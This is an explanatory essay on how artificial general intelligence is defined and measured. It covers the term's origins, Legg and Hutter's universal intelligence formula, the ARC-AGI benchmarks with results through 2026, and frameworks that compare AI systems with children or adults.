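# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined, and whether it would match a young child's range of solvable problems

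## What is artificial general intelligence, and where does the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can solve about as wide a range of problems as humans can. The name caught on in the early 2000s among researchers who wanted to distinguish such a machine from the AI programs of the day, each of which did one kind of thing. Several large AI companies now say they intend to build it. People still disagree about how wide the range has to be, how well the machine has to perform, and which humans to compare it with. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* that researchers had argued otherwise in recent papers.

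### Narrow and general systems

Narrow AI means a system built or trained for one kind of task. The usual example is a chess program, which may beat every living player but be unable to play checkers or answer a letter. Most narrow systems do more routine work. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) mentions programs that read zip codes, filter spam or detect credit card fraud.

A large language model, by contrast, can do many kinds of task. It learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, and people then use the same model to summarize a report, write code, plan a holiday or explain a joke. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), a magazine article based on interviews with AI researchers, describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. This comparison distinguishes generality,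 which is how wide a range of problems a system can handle, from performance, which is how well it does on a given task, usually relative to people.

Early AI researchers treated skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Computers overtook the best human players in the 1990s, but this did not lead to general intelligence. Combining many narrow programs would not obviously produce it either. MIRI imagines such a "Kludge AI", superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and does not consider it generally intelligent, because it might be unable to solve problems its programs don't cover or apply what it learned in one area to another.

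### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper discusses the arms race that self-replicating factories and advanced AI might set off. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take a person's place in almost any part of "industrial or military operations" that requires human thought. He added that they need not resemble the brain or be conscious. He cared most about whether they could replace people, who get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. He thought these limitations had always restricted how fast a country could arm itself, and that machines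 able to run a mine, fly an airplane or plan a battle would remove that restriction.

Hardly anyone adopted the phrase. A few years later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on attempts to build thinking machines. Its working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people because narrow AI is real too, so he emailed friends for a better one. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel writes that the winning suggestion came in about 2002 from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, date it to 2001 and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Legg is one of their co-authors, so he presumably had a say in the date. Goertzel was less certain of the source in a podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*,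 where he said the proposal came from either Legg or another researcher, Peter Voss.

Legg supplied a name more than a definition. According to Goertzel, part of the reasoning was that psychologists already used "general intelligence", or the "g factor", for what IQ tests are supposed to measure. A machine version would therefore be artificial general intelligence. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but philosophers were already using that term for a thesis about whether computers can have minds. It also implied that every existing program was weak, which seemed inaccurate for the chess computer Deep Blue.

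The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, has a 2007 copyright date. Its preface, which Burnell and colleagues quote, describes AGI as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve many sorts of complex problems and learn to solve new ones that they knew nothing about when they were built. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel also want a program to have "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Gubrud's machine could be an unfeeling substitute for a factory manager, whereas theirs has something like an inner life. The five abilities they list include getting better at new types of problem with experience. They also warned against taking "general" too literally, even for people, who are quick with faces, speech and social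 situations, which evolution equipped them for, but slow and clumsy with much else.

Goertzel and his collaborator Bruce Klein held a first workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and a yearly conference began in Memphis in 2008. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled discovering at the workshop how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them for fear of looking foolish. The term has since spread from this small group to company charters and contracts, and has picked up new meanings.

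### What a definition has to settle

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide, among other things, how many kinds of problem the machine must handle. No real system could handle all of them. Goertzel grants that every actual intelligence is better at some kinds of problem than others, and the one fully general agent he points to, a mathematical construction called AIXI, would need infinite computing power. So the usual requirement is that the machine handle most problems, or most of those that people can solve.

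Definitions also differ on how well a system must perform. Some researchers require only a wide range of tasks, since the range is what "general" refers to, and would accept a system that does nearly all of them badly, as the first language models did. Others require human-level performance on every task, so they have to specify which people the machine is compared with. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the scale Legg now uses. On it, "minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" can do everything human minds have managed, including composing symphonies and devising new scientific theories. MIRI notes that a test requiring a machine to pass the vocational exams for a long list of occupations would probably demand more than any single human could do.

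People also disagree about how much time and what equipment to allow. A program that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Equipment is harder to settle because AI companies rarely release a model without a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act during a test. Harnesses can change results a lot. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems with each other or with people. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. The same OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate the whole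 system, including the harness, since that is what people will use. They admit that this is a bit like deciding that someone has become more intelligent because you handed them a calculator.

People have long disagreed about whether AGI needs a body. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* In the "coffee test", which grew out of a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the coffee and the coffee machine, and make a cup. By contrast, *AGI*, a short overview by METR, which evaluates AI models, limits its working definition to non-physical work, but at expert level and including projects that last for months.

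Much of today's AI falls between a text-only program and a robot. A multimodal model takes in text and images, and sometimes sound or video, so it can identify the coffee maker in a photograph of a kitchen. An embodied system acts through a physical or simulated body, and its movements change what it perceives next. It has to open a cupboard to find out what is inside, and its actions can create new problems, such as spilled milk.

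The last choice, perhaps the deepest, is whether to define AGI by what a system can already do or by how readily it learns to do something else. This question comes up far more often with machines than with humans. Most people would expect a competent adult to manage both, but a developer can train a system on a vast number of examples until it performs one task superbly and is still unable to do the next. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* (2012), the opening chapter of a later book on the field's foundations, emphasizes learning, in the form of an ability to generalize broadly to fundamentally new areas, while some of the best-known company definitions emphasize the work a system does.

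### Same facts, different verdicts

Two people can agree on all of a model's test results and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Suppose a model drafts contracts, translates novels and debugs code as well as most professionals do, but needed a large part of the internet to learn how and can't pick up a new board game from an afternoon's play. Someone who judges it by the range of things it does and how well it does them might call it AGI, while someone who thinks general intelligence means learning new things quickly from little experience might say it isn't close.

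In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI arrived with language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would learn better from much less reading. The two could agree that language models do a great many things and read a great deal, and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

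Toner attributes the growing importance of these disagreements to AI's uneven progress. AI has developed a jagged profile, far above human level in some areas and below it in others, so a system can satisfy one definition years before it satisfies the next. People who use the vague term therefore no longer have roughly the same thing in mind. If machines had instead improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a high schooler and then a PhD graduate, one machine would have satisfied all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose among them.

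### The young child as a yardstick

One proposal is that a machine with general intelligence should be able to solve about the range of problems that a typically developing child of about three to six can solve without training on each one. These problems include fetching a toy from behind the sofa, noticing that a friend is looking for it in the wrong place, and joining a game whose rules nobody has properly explained. Childlike competence is a name for the everyday physical, social and learning abilities needed to solve them. This definition is unusual because it requires great breadth but almost no expertise. It also requires the ability to learn and, in most versions, a body.

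However, people can mean different things by the claim. They may mean that a young child's range of solvable problems is a minimum requirement, so a machine without it isn't AGI even if it can prove many theorems. On that reading, a machine with the child's range might still fall short for other reasons, such as being unable to do any adult's job.

Or they may intend the child's abilities as a sufficient sign, so that a machine with those abilities already has general intelligence and only needs schooling. A machine without them might still show general intelligence in some other way. Pennachin and Goertzel took this view of the Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a human in a typed conversation. They thought passing it would be enough for general intelligence, but that a machine could have general intelligence and fail.

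A more modest view treats the child's range as a first milestone for engineers to aim at before adult abilities, much as a child learns to get around a house and get along with other people before learning a trade. Someone with this view can accept that a machine might reach AGI by another route, and that a machine with a four-year-old's abilities would still have most of the way to go.

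## What makes problem solving general?

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people. A few researchers have tried to define general problem solving without using human scores, so that the same definition would cover a person, a dog and a chess computer.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, worked on such a definition with Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions of human intelligence that experts had proposed and condensed them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as a formula:

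Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The Greek letter π (pi) stands for the agent, which is anything that chooses what to do next based on what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys. The letter μ (mu) stands for an environment, which responds to each action with something to observe and a reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

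V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π collects in environment μ, averaged over chance outcomes. Legg and Hutter only include environments where the total reward is at most 1, so V is always between 0 and 1. V counts rewards from the start, so slow learners score lower because they miss rewards while working out how the environment works.

K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The term 2^(−K(μ)) turns complexity into a weight, which halves with each extra bit. The sign Σ means "add up over every environment that a computer could simulate". The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

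Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter also want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test.

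To illustrate the weighting, suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. No interesting environment is that simple, but the arithmetic is the same. A specialist gets a perfect score in the simplest environment and zero in the others. A generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
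| 3 bits | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.25 | about 0.244 |

The specialist scores slightly higher than the generalist overall, although it fails in two of the three environments. The simplest environment has about 62% of the total weight, so the generalist would need to score more than about 0.62 in every environment to overtake the specialist. A different specialist, perfect in the 5-bit environment and useless elsewhere, would get a total of only 0.031.

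This example is a bit unfair to the generalist, because the real sum includes infinitely many more environments in which it could score points. But it does show that a high total needn't mean an even spread of ability, since success in simple environments adds the most. Chess is a complicated environment, so the chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, since that program can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. They aren't sure that humans would do especially well either, because so much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from human senses.

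The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. Such a change hardly matters for a description a million bits long, but it matters a good deal for very short ones, which carry most of the weight. If another language needed 4 bits to describe the simplest toy environment and the descriptions of the others stayed the same length, the specialist's total would fall to about 0.063, below the generalist's total of about 0.131.

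Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those will still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. A practical test could only try an agent in a limited sample of environments and estimate their complexity.

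Legg and Hutter would keep a clean definition of intelligence and accept that every test of it is imperfect. They argue, by analogy with randomness, that if people defined intelligence as passing a particular set of tests, someone could build a system that passed them all but lacked the property the tests were meant to detect.

### Learning from little

An agent scores higher under the formula if it learns quickly within an environment, but the score doesn't depend on how the agent became capable. If programmers supplied an agent with ready-made strategies for thousands of simple environments, it could score as well as one that worked out those strategies for itself.

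François Chollet, the software engineer behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks this misses the main thing. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for what the system already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the tasks were from anything it had met. Suppose one student learns a card game in ten minutes and another needs a month of coaching to play it equally well. On Chollet's definition, the first student is more intelligent, unless she grew up playing something similar. The adjustment for prior knowledge and experience can be very large for machines, because developers can train them on a vast number of examples.

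Pei Wang, who wrote the 2012 chapter on AGI with Ben Goertzel, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that the system has limited processing power, and that problems can arise at any moment, may need a quick answer, and may not resemble earlier ones. Someone whose car breaks down on the way to a wedding, for example, has to act without knowing enough about engines or being able to consider every option. A program that sorts a list of numbers by a method that always works doesn't face these constraints, so Wang wouldn't call it intelligent, however useful it is.

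AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's scale, but it falls outside Wang's definition because it has unlimited computing power, and Wang's definition requires a system to work with limited resources. Wang's definition describes real minds better, but it doesn't provide a score, so it is hard to use to compare the intelligence of two systems.

### From a definition to a test: ARC-AGI-3

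Several tests are built on Chollet's definition. The oldest, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), is a collection of puzzles that each show a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains the design. Every puzzle is unique, so memorized answers shouldn't help, and each gives too few examples for statistical pattern matching. The puzzles use only "core knowledge", such as that objects persist and shapes have an inside and an outside. If everyone starts with the same relevant knowledge, differences in scores should come from differences in learning.

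Ordinary language models did badly on these puzzles for years, and began to do well only when developers trained them to reason at length before answering. The Foundation suspects that some of the later progress came from training on similar puzzles. It notes that a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of them, then train on the solutions until little was left to work out during the test. When testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, it referred to the numbers by the right colors, although nobody had told it which number meant which color. The Foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC-AGI data. If so, the model had experience that the test was supposed to rule out.

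ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can use at most a few keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. If so, they took this as a sign that the games were too similar. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could get past the introductory level by luck.

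The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it plays a game, compared with a human baseline. Thinking between actions doesn't count. The Foundation chose this measure because a player who tries everything uses many more actions than one who quickly understands the game.

In March, the ARC Prize Foundation put the best AI systems below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78%. The low score still puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test harness. When OpenAI let the model retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, the model finished all six levels of a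 game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September, scoring 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one that preserved its reasoning. In the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. This setup helps compare models from different companies on equal terms, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But human players remember their reasoning between moves, so the higher score seems fairer to compare with theirs.

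In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra completed 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed the same level. On average, it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that people would remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

Other models have caught up since. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all from November. Scores with the standard harness are still lower. *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report (Faisal, 2026), gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Smaller models can do well on one version of the test and badly on another. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, gets 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original grid puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to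 discover the goal for itself. What it learned about finding rules in grids did not help it much there.

Astra has passed Chollet's test of intelligence on the measure that ARC-AGI-3 uses, which starts counting at the first move. Chollet's definition also takes into account everything a system learned beforehand. Astra had been trained on far more text than any human player had read, while the human players had spent their lives handling objects and playing games. The designers tried to make this prior experience irrelevant by using games unlike any others. Nobody has a good way to check how far they succeeded, particularly for a model whose training data is secret.

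ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is true of hardly anything outside a computer. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Legg and Hutter would have expected this change, since they thought any fixed set of tests could only approximate what it was meant to measure, though it can easily look like moving the goalposts.

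### Is any intelligence general?

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there is no general intelligence, natural or artificial, because intelligence consists of different abilities that trade off against each other rather than a single quantity. Exploring requires trying unlikely things and tolerating failure, which conflicts with using what you already know and sticking to what works. She thinks children lean towards exploring and adults towards using what they know.

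Trade-offs like this rule out a mind that is best at everything, but they still allow one mind to have a wider range than another. A pocketknife is a poor saw and a mediocre screwdriver, but it does more jobs than a bread knife. People can also switch between exploring and using what they know. The games in ARC-AGI-3 require both, and members of the public managed them without special preparation.

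Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, is among the researchers who want to drop the term AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that humans seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. People are also bad at echolocation. On this account, humans are remarkably able to adapt within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for.

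Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in the way a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and add that it wouldn't matter much if it were true. Real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

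That seems right, but it's less damaging than it sounds. Most possible problems have no pattern at all, like reciting a phone book with a trillion random entries, and we learn very little about a mind from its failure at them. Goldfeder and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they use the "no free lunch" theorem against definitions that cover everything computable. In its usual form, the theorem is that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems, counted equally, but Legg and Hutter don't count them equally. Their definition also gives every agent a score, so it can be useful even if no machine masters every environment. Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly that a system with a fixed energy budget will usually do better at a few tasks if it doesn't have to spend that budget on thousands of others.

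They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. This is close to Chollet's view, and they object mainly to his use of the word "general" for something he admits is general only in a limited sense. They insist that the word matters because people who believe humans are general may try to copy humans instead of aiming for something better. But their own definition requires someone to decide which tasks are important.

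Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a statement like "this system is an AGI" is undefined, and so neither true nor false, until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. The toy environments from earlier illustrate this dependence, because changing only the weights changes which agent scores higher. The specialist beats the generalist by 0.25 to 0.244 with Legg and Hutter's weights, but the generalist wins by 0.6 to 0.33 with equal weights.

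Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as an AGI. How much this matters depends on the kind of change. If a system must succeed on 95% of tasks and barely does, giving slightly more weight to the tasks it fails will push it below the threshold, but its average performance will hardly change. It would be more worrying if merely rewording a question made the system fail, because then two similar-looking sets of tasks could produce very different results.

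A common reply to all these critics is that humans are still far more general than chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has made this argument for years. Neither species evolved to do chemistry or travel by air, but only humans learned to do them. Some of the difference comes from culture, since no one could have worked out chemistry alone. But psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by the same books and conversation as a child, and none learned algebra.

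This reply shows that one mind can have a much wider range than another, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". It doesn't show that humans are general in an absolute sense, and the critics are probably right that nothing is. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees doesn't depend much on how the tasks are weighted. A chimpanzee would outscore a human if climbing counted for nearly everything, but it's hard to think of a broad mix of problems on which it would. Comparisons between humans and current AI are more sensitive to the weights, because each is far better than the other at many things.

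Generality is therefore a matter of degree, relative to a set of problems that someone has to choose. The problems humans can solve are an obvious choice, since they include most of the ones people want a machine to solve. The problems a young child can solve are a smaller set, which leaves out chemistry but includes many everyday physical problems, such as getting around furniture.

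## Which people is the machine compared with, and how is it scored?

"Human level" could mean the level of a surgeon, a high school graduate or someone who never learned to read. The best-known attempts to measure AGI all compare machines with adults. But they use different groups of adults and combine the results in different ways, so a machine could pass one test and fail another.

### Ranking machines against skilled adults

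Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, reviewed nine definitions of AGI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They proposed a scale instead of a single threshold, much like the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They rate each system separately for generality and performance.

Generality has two levels, narrow and general, and performance has six. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or group of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table gives some of the examples that Morris and colleagues chose in 2023.

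| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small tasks online for pay |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
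| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | The chess program Stockfish | None yet |

Above level 1, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A machine that writes English essays is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English, since outperforming people who aren't would prove little. The comparison group therefore changes from task to task. A Competent AGI would have to match the median translator at translating and the median programmer at programming, and no single person could do that across most kinds of skilled work.

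It's easy to lose track of which people the machine is compared with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates Competent AGI with "median human-level" performance on most cognitive tasks, although the median human can't program at all. Morris and colleagues make the same mistake when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. Their own definition requires it to beat 90% of the people who can draw.

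A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The models therefore counted as Emerging AGI. That rating is badly out of date at least for mathematics, where OpenAI's models have since solved long-standing open problems.

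Morris and colleagues didn't build a test or specify which tasks count and how many a system has to pass. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, because people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. They also wrote that to show a machine isn't an AGI at some level, one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the machine can't. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because a machine that passed 95% of a long list of tasks would still fail many that people can do.

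On this scale, physical abilities make a system more general but aren't required for AGI. Morris and colleagues allowed that a machine might need a body to learn some of what it has to know about the world. But they considered what they call metacognitive abilities essential, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

### An intelligence test for machines

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare each system with a well-educated adult and score it from 0% to 100%. A score of 100% means the system is an AGI, which they define as matching or exceeding such a person in both the range of mental tasks it can handle and how well it handles them.

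Hendrycks and colleagues decided what to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists arrived at the theory by giving people many tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on others, so those tests probably measure the same ability. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth 10% of the total, to reward breadth. They then divided each ability further. General knowledge, for instance, has 2% each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

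The table shows the results for the two models they tested, with each ability out of 10.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra and probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
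| Working memory | Updating a short list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retelling a story after a delay | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Keeping a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

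Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2, so the scores are more useful for seeing how the method works than for judging today's AI. Neither model got any points for storing new information in long-term memory, even though GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics.

The "well-educated adult" in this definition is partly hypothetical, because the scores don't come from comparing the models with a sample of people. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, rather than everything such people collectively know. But their sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many educated adults could answer one of these, but I suspect few could answer both.

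Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. For example, a person who can repeat nine digits can almost always reverse three. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 downloadable language models written versions of 13 psychological tasks. The models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people. But they reversed three digits correctly only 61% of the time, against 96% for people, even though the digits were still in their input.

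Hou and colleagues then sorted the tasks into groups that psychologists would recognize, such as working memory and social reasoning. A model's scores on the other tasks in a group predicted its score on a given task no more reliably than when the tasks were grouped at random. Most of these models were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so the strongest models might behave differently. Still, a tester should be wary of concluding from a few memory tasks that a machine has a good memory.

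### Comparing machines with a sample of real people

Burnell and colleagues complained in March 2026 that existing benchmarks lacked robust comparisons with human performance. Their own framework, also from Google DeepMind, lists ten "faculties". Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
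- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once.

Their protocol has three steps. Testers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, so the system can't have seen the answers in training, and have an independent party check the results. Next they give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentiles instead of a single score.

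Burnell and colleagues compare the machine with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high school diploma. They chose adults because they want to predict how a system will do in real situations, many of which require knowledge and abilities that develop fully only in adulthood, usually with the help of formal education.

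Burnell and colleagues illustrated the framework with three made-up systems, and nobody seems to have published a full profile of a real one. Half of the faculties lacked good tests, so Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Turn Bench, a prize-winning entry for executive functions, is a set of simple games. In some of them, the player can either gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Anthropic's Claude Haiku once spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", and kept building. zxsimon, one of the two designers, reports in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that all five human testers found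 the games quite trivial. Five testers are far from a representative sample, and zxsimon also doubts that success in such games carries over to real work.

Another task from the contest became part of *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026). Before each question, a model chooses to answer for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. If hints weren't available, a model that could accurately judge its chance of being right would decline whenever that chance was below one in four.

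Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, a group led from Cambridge, used a different method to profile six AI systems in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026). They had a language model rate how much each question in existing benchmarks demands of 18 abilities, then estimated each system's strength in each ability from its answers. Scores varied more between abilities than between model families, so different companies' models seem to share many of the same strengths and weaknesses. The group hasn't yet profiled people in the same way, though they think it would be possible.

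### Averages can hide a missing ability

Suppose one system scores 100% on eight of ten abilities and 0% on the other two, while a second system scores 80% on all ten. Both average 80%, but their lowest scores are 0% and 80%. If the first system can't see or form new memories, it might answer written questions very well but still be a very poor personal assistant, because it would have to relearn its owner's habits every day. The second system would make more mistakes on written questions, but it could attempt every category of task.

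GPT-5 averaged 57% on the Hendrycks test, and its lowest score on any ability was zero. If it had been perfect at everything except storing memories, it would have averaged 90%. But a system can only average 100% if it scores 100% on every ability. Averaging the abilities with equal weights therefore affects how close a machine seems to AGI, but not which machines qualify by reaching 100%.

An average score is less misleading for a person than for a machine, because people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others. A person with perfect scores on eight abilities and zero on two would probably have a neurological problem.

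The alternative is to judge a system by its weakest ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an index that takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities, and the system reaches a given level only if it passes the threshold in every family. Less formally, Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses.

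Most people would fail that standard. Half of the sample is below the median on any one faculty, and it isn't always the same half. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true share is higher because people who score well on one faculty tend to score well on the others. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would meet the standard.

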